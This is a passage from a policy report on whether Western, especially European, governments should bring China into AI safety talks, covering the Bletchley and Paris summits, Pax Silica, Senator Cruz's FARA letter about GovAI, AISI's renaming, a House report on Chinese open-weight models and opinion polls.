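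Careful drafting can deal with some of this. The Bletchley Declaration named deliberate misuse and loss of control as risks, so China's signature did not make criticism of its government count as a safety risk. But if a text is general and leaves "safety" undefined, Beijing can quote it to justify treating such criticism as a risk.

In a harsher version of the argument, China wants international rules in order to slow its rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, in Virginia, and the physicist Michael Hochberg point out that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them. A country in that position gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They argue that American courts would enforce an agreement against American companies, while the Communist Party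 would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They see the World AI Cooperation Organization, Beijing's proposed new body, as a way to slow the leader and spread its technology.

The evidence that China gains prestige from these forums is stronger than the evidence that it can use them to slow anyone down. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Paris statement limits what a company may build, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. No Western country has joined the Chinese organization, so it has no power over the leading American laboratories. Keeping China out of a Western summit would deny it some prestige, but China would still have its seat and its allies at the UN.

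### Promises that nobody can check

Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI gives arms inspectors nothing comparable to missiles to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with "no inspectable change in inventory". They think the resources that matter, which are computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, cannot be inspected or capped. According to a closing note, Claude, an American AI model, largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, from ideas that one author had developed in conversation with it.

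Their second premise is that Beijing would cheat. They compare China with Germany between the wars, which broke the Treaty of Versailles without facing serious consequences, and with the Soviet Union, whose record on arms treaties they call extremely poor. In a more recent case, closer to AI, China and the United States agreed in 2015 to limit hacking. Even people at CNAS who support new talks describe Beijing's compliance as poor, and CEPA's Elly Rostoum thinks the deal no longer has any force, if it ever did.

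The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* describes two ways a treaty can fail. A country may leave openly and build what it likes while its former partners remain bound, or it may stay in and cheat. R Street's example of open departure is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, but it had to give two years' notice, and until then the treaty had spared all five countries an expensive competition. A similar notice period in an AI agreement would offer less protection, since two years is a very long time in AI.

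Dodge and Hochberg's position on inspection is hard to reconcile with their own proposal. They want strict controls on chips, cloud access to them, and even chips already in use abroad. A government that can trace all of this could probably verify compliance with at least part of a limit on computing power. They concede that today's controls have gaps. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking to use such chips through cloud services. The best defence of their position is that customs officers can stop a shipment without China's help, while a treaty would need inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

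Methods for checking computing power are still immature, so the objection is strong against signing a binding limit on training now. It is much weaker against promises whose violation would be obvious. For example, if China promised to stop its companies from publishing the weights of models that could help make biological weapons, anyone with an internet connection could see whether such weights had appeared.

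### Chips at the negotiating table

A critic who thought a safety agreement would be harmless could still oppose negotiating one. The argument is that China wants American chips and will ask for them in return for cooperation on safety, and that an American president who wants a successful summit may be tempted to agree.

At the first official American and Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who hoped to get the export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie recommends rejecting any deal that trades chips for safety, but people can oppose such deals and still support talking to China. Singer, who works at Carnegie, defended China's invitation to Bletchley.

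Some evidence also suggests that presidents might give way. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* quotes IFP's Saif Khan on fears in Congress that Trump would offer Xi downgraded chips as a concession in trade talks. In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best. CNAS (2026) estimated that the rule that followed could allow sales with the computing power of nearly 900,000 H200s, or up to 2.3 million if officials approved every type of chip it covered. According to Williams and Badgi, the administration also paused plans that December to punish China for a vast hack of American telephone networks, because officials feared endangering the trade deal.

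At a CSIS (2026) event in May, one speaker described a planned AI safety protocol as mostly an extension of a Biden-era agreement. The speaker called the protocol, the lack of new chip controls and other American concessions, taken together, "a grand bargain for China".

These cases show that Washington will soften its policy to get a deal, but the deals concerned trade. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls in Beijing. China has also not behaved quite as the argument predicts. Williams and Badgi wrote that by late May Nvidia had reportedly shipped no H200s to China, because the Communist Party had restricted purchases. A government desperate for chips would presumably have let its companies buy them.

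The obvious precaution is to negotiate safety and chips separately. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiating over export controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and would combine a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure" through export controls, in the hope of changing Beijing's calculations.

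### Room for talks about accidents

Remler and his CNAS colleague Jacob Stokes suggest what a narrow dialogue might cover. If an AI system attacked the wrong computer network, or an unmanned Chinese ship collided with an American one, each government would need to know quickly whether the other had meant it. Stokes and Remler want officers to discuss such cases in advance, and experts to work out what the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons requires in practice.

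Most of the arguments for keeping China at a distance do not rule out a private channel for calls about incidents such as collisions. Such a call does not reduce the American lead, and the officer who takes it can often check the facts independently. A private channel also does not help China win developing countries' votes, though it may still give China some status. CEPA's James Lewis thinks one of Xi's aims in meeting Trump is to assert China's standing as America's equal. Chip controls would be at risk only if the negotiators agreed to discuss chips.

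Stokes and Remler even give a hawkish reason to talk, arguing that diplomats can use the channel to deliver firm warnings and that other countries will blame Beijing if China walks out or grandstands. R Street would also talk to China but sign no agreements. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, call multilateral frameworks a diversion at best and want the United States to deny China the technology without seeking its cooperation.

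People who have dealt with Beijing tend to expect little progress. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a poll in which veterans of official and unofficial dialogues rated 12 possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the veterans of official talks gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, one of them nuclear risk. A few days before Xi came to Washington in September 2026, Allison predicted a hotline, a working group or a framework for more talks at best. The two presidents agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents, roughly what he had predicted.

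Another CEPA fellow, Emily Otto, saw more common ground because neither government wants an AI that improves itself until nobody can control it. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and 16 colleagues went further, urging Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on the development, testing and use of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

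### The House chairmen's report

By late 2026 the concern in Washington extended to ordinary business software. On 20 November Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies had used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

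The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee began their investigation in April, when they warned Airbnb in a letter that Chinese models censor and manipulate information. Airbnb's chief executive had called Alibaba's model "fast and cheap". The investigators also asked whether American strategy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

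In their foreword to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen compare these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, a comparison Truss had also made about China's place at Bletchley. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Garbarino and Moolenaar think AI will be harder to remove because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

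The most serious evidence in the foreword concerns cyber attacks. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's latest model could build complete tools for breaking into computers. Its ability was comparable to that of an American model that its makers had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu had published the weights, and someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power could remove the safeguards. The chairmen also describe attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model.

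Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) told Smalley that companies would, as always, ignore security to save money. He blamed Beijing for using state policy and capital to kill competition, but also thought the United States was not seriously competing in cheap open models. *Two Loops*, published in March by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, had described how open models and Chinese manufacturing reinforce each other, since using cheap AI in factories produces data for improving the models.

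The chairmen make a good case for tracking Chinese models and for building American alternatives. But the Zhipu example shows that keeping China at a distance can achieve little. Banning the model from federal contracts would not stop a criminal in another country from downloading it. Only Zhipu or the Chinese government could have kept the weights private. Zhipu, under its new name Z.ai, has signed the call for red lines. A promise not to release such weights would be more useful than that signature, but someone would have to ask the company for it.

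### The European case

Dragoș Tudorache, then a Romanian member of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act, gave the clearest European statement of the allies-first view a week after the Bletchley summit. He told a conference in Brussels that democracies understood technology and its role in society in the same way, and should first align with each other as closely as they could. He said they should then have "a proper conversation with China" and deal with the bigger risks in a framework that included it (Pitchers, *Can the EU and its allies cooperate with China on AI safety*).

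Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS spoke at the same event. She was optimistic about contact between engineers and companies but thought governments would find engagement harder, because Beijing wanted to use bodies such as the UN to legitimize its domestic approach, which sets aside individual rights whenever state security is at stake. She called this a dilemma for democracies that wanted to engage, but did not tell them not to. Remler made much the same argument about Beijing at CNAS in 2026, so this part of the hawkish case is made in Europe as well as in Washington.

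MERICS's *AI entanglements* identified 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors at both European and Chinese institutions. Researchers in Britain worked on about 47% of them. The share of Britain's AI papers with a Chinese co-author rose from 11% in 2017 to 21% in 2021. British partners appeared on only about 3% of China's English-language papers, so Britain had more to lose than China if the collaboration stopped.

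The study found much that would worry China hawks. In 16,386 of the papers, the Chinese partners included institutions that the military controlled or had close ties to. About half of the papers disclosed their funding, and China had paid for 80% of those. In 2022 a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich wrote with colleagues at a Chinese military university about extracting data from satellite and aerial images, a step towards automated targeting. A researcher at Huddersfield helped design a way to spot "abnormal" behaviour on surveillance video, with partners whose university runs laboratories with China's police ministry.

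The large figure includes much harmless work, since Chinese universities with military ties also study medicine and the environment. MERICS therefore looked at both the partner and the subject of the research. It recommended stopping the most dangerous projects and managing the risks of others, for instance by vetting staff and students in joint laboratories. It opposed ending cooperation altogether because Europeans benefit from joint research on drug discovery and cancer detection, and from China's strength in computer vision. MERICS also thought that ending cooperation would lose chances to make AI safer. Its approach is closer to Bucknall and colleagues' than to Dodge and Hochberg's.

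More recent evidence of European caution comes largely from governments and security agencies. Williams and Badgi report that in April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners in Germany and elsewhere joined an American warning about Chinese hackers who hide behind networks of household devices. Remler notes that European allies have shown interest in joint action on Chinese AI, though no such action has followed. Hochberg, who supports the harder American view, is a visiting scholar at the University of Cambridge, where Ó hÉigeartaigh also works.

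### How allies first differs from exclusion

Tudorache saw keeping China out as a stage in the negotiations, during which the democracies would settle their own position before bringing China in. Dodge and Hochberg do not anticipate bringing China in later, because they think it would join an agreement only if its leaders expected an advantage, however much Western governments agreed among themselves.

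Tudorache wanted allies to agree on what to say to China. Some American proposals also put allies first, but are meant to help them coordinate what they withhold from it. The MATCH Act, which the Select Committee supports, would require American officials to seek matching export restrictions from allies before taking further steps. Remler wants the State Department to meet a core group of allies every month to share information about Chinese AI and coordinate action.

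Governments can keep China at a distance and still engage with it, as the EU does by belonging to Pax Silica and supporting the UN dialogue. They can also study Chinese systems without inviting anyone from China. Remler complains that AISI has "never once mentioned a Chinese model" in its publications. Since Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, AISI could test those without Beijing's permission or help.

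The practical weakness of the allies-first approach is that nobody has said how much agreement among democracies would be enough before inviting China. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration that all 27 EU members accepted. If China must wait until Washington and Brussels agree about AI, it may wait for decades, which would amount to exclusion. Washington has not waited for its allies either, since Trump agreed to his own dialogue with Xi in September 2026. A European government that waits for the democracies to agree could find that the United States and China have already settled the questions it cared about.

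## Where European engagement has met American resistance

European work on AI safety has met American opposition several times since late 2024. Although many people in Washington strongly object to engaging China, a senator's complaint about GovAI and the quarrel at the Paris summit were mostly about European regulation. China mattered more when governments chose the members of a network of AI safety institutes, and most of all in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership.

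### Senator Cruz's letter about GovAI

On 21 November 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, asking whether GovAI had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The act requires anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign "principal" to disclose the relationship and the money involved. That week GovAI and AISI were holding an invitation-only conference in San Francisco on frontier safety frameworks, which are AI companies' policies for handling dangerous capabilities.

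In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz listed GovAI's political activities. GovAI had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and lobbied officials in Washington. It also belonged to a consortium run by the American AI safety institute, and a draft federal guideline on the misuse of AI models cited its work several times. GovAI had disclosed some of this itself, in an annual report that Cruz drew on.

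Cruz's legal argument was shaky. FARA requires the agent to register, not the foreign party the agent works for. Cruz called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent", which would make it the foreign party, but concluded that GovAI should register. He mentioned its "research collaborations" with AISI without showing that the British government directed or paid for any of GovAI's work in America. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), took Cruz to mean that foreigners controlled GovAI's American branch, which Cruz had called a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. By 2026 GovAI described the reverse structure, with the American organization controlling the British one.

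Cruz wrote that European governments had spent years on "heavy-handed regulation" of American internet technology and had "now moved to regulate within the United States, too". He called AISI Britain's "AI regulator", although it has no power to regulate and tests companies' models by agreement. He also treated AISI and the EU's AI Act as parts of one European approach, though Britain had no comparable law. He mainly feared that rules against disinformation and bias would let officials censor speech they disliked, and he cited the EU's action against Elon Musk's company X. He also objected that the Biden administration was working with Britain and the EU on AI without instructions from Congress.

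China comes up in one paragraph near the end of the six-page letter. Cruz warned that tying American policy to foreign agendas would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation". He said China was building AI ecosystems abroad instead of imposing "onerous, unnecessary regulations". He did not accuse GovAI of contact with Chinese institutions or mention China's invitation to Bletchley. The comparison was misleading, because China already had AI rules of its own, including mandatory labels on deepfakes. Cruz used competition with China as a reason to reject European rules, which he would probably have opposed anyway. His press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, described Europeans as "seeking to hamstring US AI development".

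GovAI replied that it knew of the request and, "if required, will cooperate fully with the relevant authorities", according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. It called itself "a strictly independent organisation". Cruz had released the letter at the start of December, too late to disrupt the conference, and had set a deadline of 12 December. The Justice Department did not immediately tell FedScoop whether it would answer him.

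The Justice Department has not announced any action against GovAI. Garland left office in January 2025, and the department soon limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage", according to the law firm Saul Ewing (2026). The department told the unit that enforces the act to focus on civil enforcement and guidance, so a civil case remained possible. GovAI opened its Washington fellowship later that year. The letter still showed British institutes that ordinary policy advice could bring an accusation of foreign influence.

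Cruz, who became the committee's chairman in 2025, continued to object to Europe's approach to AI after his interest in GovAI ended. He investigated an American non-profit, the Future of Privacy Forum, and accused it of using federal grants to promote left-wing AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* complained of "European-style regulations".

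Other Republicans have invoked FARA because of China itself. Rep. Gooden's office (2026) wrote to the Justice Department in July 2026, asking it to check whether groups involved in American debates on AI were disclosing money connected to "adversarial governments". Senator Tom Cotton requested an investigation of groups protesting against data centres, and told Fox News that "Communist China" wanted to "kneecap our processing power to win the AI race". A European institute that convenes talks with Chinese officials would be more exposed to this sort of complaint than GovAI was to Cruz's.

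### Vance's warning in Paris

Vice-President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, which China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, also attended. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He devoted much of the speech to European regulation, criticizing the EU's rules on online content and data protection. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

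Vance then said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes. He told America's friends that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long term". He said a country that did so was chaining itself to an "authoritarian master" that would try to seize its information infrastructure. He did not name China, but he gave cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples, and most listeners must have understood that he meant China.

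Truss had made the same argument about Huawei before Bletchley, and it has the same limits here. It is a good reason not to run a country's networks on Chinese equipment. It would also count against sharing a computing cluster with a Chinese laboratory, which Bucknall and colleagues rated as the riskiest kind of joint work. But a telephone line for reporting AI accidents would not give either country control of the other's infrastructure. Vance did not say whether China should take part in safety talks, and in 2026 his administration agreed to hold them.

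The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China and 57 other states signed. Neither government publicly objected to China's signing. Washington did not immediately explain its refusal, so the best guide to its reasons is Vance's speech, which criticized regulation far more than it criticized China.

### Whether London was following Washington

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the spokesman for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said he was not aware of the American reasons. The government added that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

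Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Many people concluded that Britain was aligning itself with the United States, and considerable evidence supports them. One Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room" to do anything but follow the United States, and feared that American companies might stop working with AISI if Britain seemed too restrictive. This is a serious concern because AISI depends on those companies for access to their models. Later in February the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a planned AI bill, partly to stay in step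 with the Trump administration. Starmer visited Trump at the end of the month hoping for an economic deal centred on technology. The subjects Kyle dropped, bias and speech, were also among those Cruz had cited three months earlier as evidence that "safety" meant censorship.

The refusal to sign is harder to explain in this way. Britain complained that the declaration said too little about danger, which Vance thought governments talked about too much. British experts with no need to please Trump made similar complaints about the summit, including some at RUSI who accused it of abandoning Bletchley's work. Kyle insisted that AISI's work would not change, and it continued to test frontier models for the catastrophic risks that Vance had dismissed as "hand-wringing". AISI had dropped the word "safety" from its name before the Americans did the same with their own institute in June.

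Washington probably influenced the timing and the language, and perhaps the decision to drop bias. Britain is less likely to have refused to sign just because the Americans refused. Signing would not have singled Britain out, since Japan, Canada and every EU member signed.

China seems to have played almost no part in the decision. Britain was trying to improve relations with Beijing at the time, even if it was also moving closer to American policy on AI. On 13 February, between the refusal in Paris and the renaming in Munich, the foreign secretary, David Lammy, received his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in London for the first UK-China strategic dialogue since 2018.

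The new name may still affect what AISI can do with Chinese researchers. An institute that works with the Home Office on crime and with intelligence agencies on weapons has more information it cannot share with them. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership of a kind China could not join. Their institutes will exchange findings on frontier AI and consider swapping staff. Sensitive reports will pass through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

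### Who chose the network's members

The international network of AI safety institutes grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU promised to work together on the science of AI safety. They made the promise at a leaders' session that did not include China, which took part only in the ministers' meeting the next day. The US Commerce and State Departments then invited members to the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not among the network's ten founding members. Kenya was a founding member although it had not signed.

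The mostly allied governments in the network had chosen one another before it existed, and the United States, its first chair, convened them, so excluding China required no vote. Before the meeting, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the Associated Press that Washington was still working out which other scientists might attend, and that every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI for bioterrorism. Judging by her remarks, the Biden administration saw some common ground with Beijing, but it did not make China a member.

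The founding governments were evidently flexible about what counted as an AI safety institute. Kenya had none, and the EU's representative was the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. China's lack of an institute until CnAISDA appeared in early 2025 therefore probably does not explain its absence, and the governments have had almost two years since then to admit CnAISDA.

Trust is a better explanation. Matt Clifford had given much the same reason for leaving China out of the Bletchley testing agreement, and it applies more strongly to a network whose members may work together on tests for biological weapons.

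American politics would have made an invitation difficult in any case. In his letter, Cruz objected to the American government's cooperation with Britain, one of its closest allies, and noted that officials from the network would still be in San Francisco when GovAI's conference opened. A Chinese delegation would have been much easier for him to attack. The dispute over European regulation therefore probably reduced China's chances, even though Cruz had not raised its membership.

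The network's European members, Britain, France and the EU, have said little in public about China's absence, and none has campaigned to end it. France invited China to sign the Paris declaration and tried to bring it to the G7, but has been far less active about the network. The most prominent European objections have come from researchers such as Ó hÉigeartaigh, who regards the exclusion as a missed opportunity. In December 2025 the network replaced "AI safety institutes" in its name with a reference to measurement, evaluation and science, and Britain became its coordinator. This role gives Britain more influence over the agenda than it had in 2024. Its October agreement with Canada suggests that it is deepening cooperation with close allies first. Canada has done the same, and convened a meeting of "like-minded" ministers on AI safety in September 2026.

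### How Europe joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica was plainly about China, though its founding declaration does not name the country. Britain signed at the launch on 12 December 2025, along with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. The Netherlands attended without signing and the EU sent observers, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*. The missing Dutch signature mattered because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

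The signatories promised to reduce "excessive dependencies" on unreliable suppliers and to give "trusted partners" access to the technology behind the AI economy. They also wanted to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control", according to The Korea Times (2025). A version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* adds that the threat comes from "countries or entities of concern", which points more directly at China. The copy on the Lithuanian government's website includes support for a "shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors". None of these passages concerns tests of dangerous models or agreements to prevent accidents.

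The EU took another six months, mainly because some members were worried about the United States. On 27 March 2026 France blocked the opening of negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. France then denied that it was alone, saying that seven other countries also wanted clarification and objected to the American refusal to negotiate, Agence Europe reported three days later. France and several others asked how the partnership related to the G7, and whether it might weaken the EU's control over its export rules and its screening of foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour and wanted a united front towards Washington, according to Euronews (2026).

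The European Commission consulted the State Department and assured member states that the declaration was a political statement without legal force. It also gave them guarantees about their own role, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece then joined at a summit in Washington. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that they joined on 23 June, while the Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June. They and six other new signatories brought the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues.

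Chinese state media appealed to the same fear of dependence that had delayed the EU. Ding Chun of Fudan University told the Global Times that Europe might have to buy more American products and accept American legal restrictions on its chips and AI equipment (Tao, 2026). The article, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, also repeated a Euronews report that French sceptics saw the partnership as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

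### The pact of November 2026

In mid-November ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which is meant to help them stop the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Britain was the only European signatory. The others were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June but did not sign the declaration. Britain has gone further than the EU in joining an American effort aimed at China, while also hoping to bring China into an agreement on AI at the G20.

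Beijing's official response was mild. On 16 November, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether the pact would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said countries should not form "exclusive groupings". About the meeting, she said only that the two sides were in communication (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). She announced no retaliation and did not mention Britain.

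Eight days later, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published a sharper attack. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the United States of turning supply chains into "instruments of strategic competition". It said the partnership's principles looked "feeble" beside a global industry, and quoted a Spanish institute's remark that the original declaration had no "implementation mechanism". It argued that restrictions would raise costs for everyone and had already helped China's chipmakers. It also said that taking part in AI governance should not become "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". This last point fits the network of institutes better than Pax Silica, which is mostly about chips and minerals.

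### Whether joining limits talks on safety

The quoted parts of the founding declaration do not forbid members to discuss AI safety with China, and members have kept meeting Chinese officials. The EU took part in the UN's dialogue in Geneva soon after it joined. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing in late November, though the subjects China announced did not include AI (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, 2026). The United States, which runs the partnership, has its own AI dialogue with China, and Trump met Xi and the Russian president in Shenzhen within days of the November pact. Washington would therefore find it hard to tell Britain that membership rules out similar talks.

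Washington has, however, considered limiting what else members of its coalition may join. At the June summit, 35 countries, including the United States, signed a statement on AI. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft letter from the State Department warning the signatories that they would probably lose their place in the American coalition if they joined China's rival framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read, according to *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that every country had the right to choose its partners.

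The document was only a draft, and its threat applied to membership of a Chinese-led framework, not to contact with China. It would have little effect on European governments at present, because no Western country has signed up to Beijing's World AI Cooperation Organization. If that organization became a serious place to negotiate about safety, a European government might have to choose between joining it and keeping its access to American technology. *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) describes limiting China's access to the resources for advanced AI as one of Washington's aims.

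The promise to protect sensitive technology, made in a supply-chain agreement that doesn't mention safety, could also hinder some joint research on verifying a treaty. For example, British and Chinese engineers might want to design a device inside a chip that would report on a developer's use of computing power. British officials could decide that sharing the chip's details would violate the spirit of the agreement.

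## Why groups outside the United States lean towards inclusion

Britain and the EU have joined Pax Silica, yet many of their research institutes and campaign groups still want China included in AI safety agreements. Groups in Washington are generally much warier. People usually explain the difference by saying that Europe has no AI lead to protect, depends on American and Chinese technology, and prefers to work through international law. They also point to Europe's trade and research ties with China, and to Washington groups' need to be heard in Congress. These explanations predict different things, so exceptions and opinion surveys can help distinguish between them.

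### What the organizations have said

It is unclear whether anyone has surveyed the organizations themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 experts about AI's future and found them worried that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, but those experts were individuals, not organizations. The positions below come from published documents, including one not cited earlier in this report, CEPA's *Tech 2030*, a plan for European and American cooperation on technology.

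| Organization | Country | Position | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Britain | Convenes dialogues with Chinese participants | *China AI Governance* |
| Chatham House | Britain | Britain's G20 plans need both American and Chinese support | *How the UK should push for safer AI* |
| CeSIA | France | Rival powers should cooperate out of self-interest | *Téléphone rouge* |
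| Centre for Future Generations | Belgium | Supports a binding international agreement, without a stated policy on Beijing | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
| MERICS | Germany | Keep research ties, but vet partners and subjects | MERICS, *AI entanglements* |
| Carnegie Endowment | United States | No institutional view; Singer backed the Bletchley invitation | Singer, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* |
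| CNAS | United States | No institutional view; Stokes and Remler want narrow talks | *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* |
| R Street Institute | United States | Talk to China but sign no agreements | *AI Dialogue with China* |
| CEPA | United States | Europe and America should align their AI standards | CEPA, *Tech 2030* |
| National Institute for Public Policy | United States | Its researcher Dodge, with Hochberg, opposes AI arms control | *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* |

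Several of these are the views of individual researchers, and the Centre for Future Generations signed an appeal that others wrote. GovAI, one of the best-known British institutes in the field, is missing because it does not appear to have taken a public position.

The organizations in the table also work in different fields, which probably explains part of the apparent difference between continents. The Oxford group and CeSIA work on AI safety, while CNAS and CEPA work on defence and foreign policy. People who work on AI accidents want China to help prevent them, but those who study China's armed forces want to keep technology away from them. MERICS, a European institute that studies China, worries about military research much as CNAS does, and an American AI safety centre at Berkeley helped to set up the red lines campaign.

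### No lead to protect

A country without leading AI companies gives up little by agreeing to limits on them. Britain is close to that position. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thinks Britain has a slim chance of competing with America and China in AI development and should aim to lead in using the technology, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. If this were the main reason for favouring inclusion, countries without a leading AI company should generally favour including China, and countries with one should be less keen.

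France and Japan are exceptions to this theory. France has Mistral, but the French government has probably done more than any other in the EU to include China. Japan has no company that rivals the American leaders, but it objected when France wanted Xi to attend the G7.

The British and American publics also seem to have similar views on choosing between safety and staying ahead. In Public First's *What does the public think about AI?*, 43% of British adults, when made to choose, preferred responsible development even if countries such as China took the lead, and 39% preferred staying at the frontier. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research put a similar choice to 2,702 registered American voters. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

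A Politico poll in September was less clear-cut. In it, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but respondents were split on slowing down if this meant falling behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). These polls were worded differently, so their exact percentages can't be compared, but the results don't suggest that Americans care far more about leading in AI than Britons do.

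Many Americans do not think their country has a lead in AI. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 Americans, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was, yet 43% called American leadership extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). The lack of a lead explains the views of companies and governments better than those of the public, because American developers would bear most of the cost of a treaty and have the money to lobby against one.

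### What Europeans think of the two powers

Europeans might want China included because they trust it more than Americans do. The first column of figures below comes from *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew survey of 45,658 people in 37 countries between February and May 2026. The other columns come from Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which draws on a survey in 25 countries in spring 2025, and show how many people had at least some trust in each power to regulate AI effectively.

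| Country | Favourable view of China | Trust China on AI | Trust the United States on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27% | 13% | 44% |
| Britain | 46% | 24% | 37% |
| France | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| Germany | 33% | 23% | 33% |
| Italy | 51% | 33% | 32% |
| Poland | 39% | 13% | 37% |
| Spain | 54% | 31% | 34% |
| Sweden | 27% | 15% | 25% |
| Japan | 11% | 7% | 41% |

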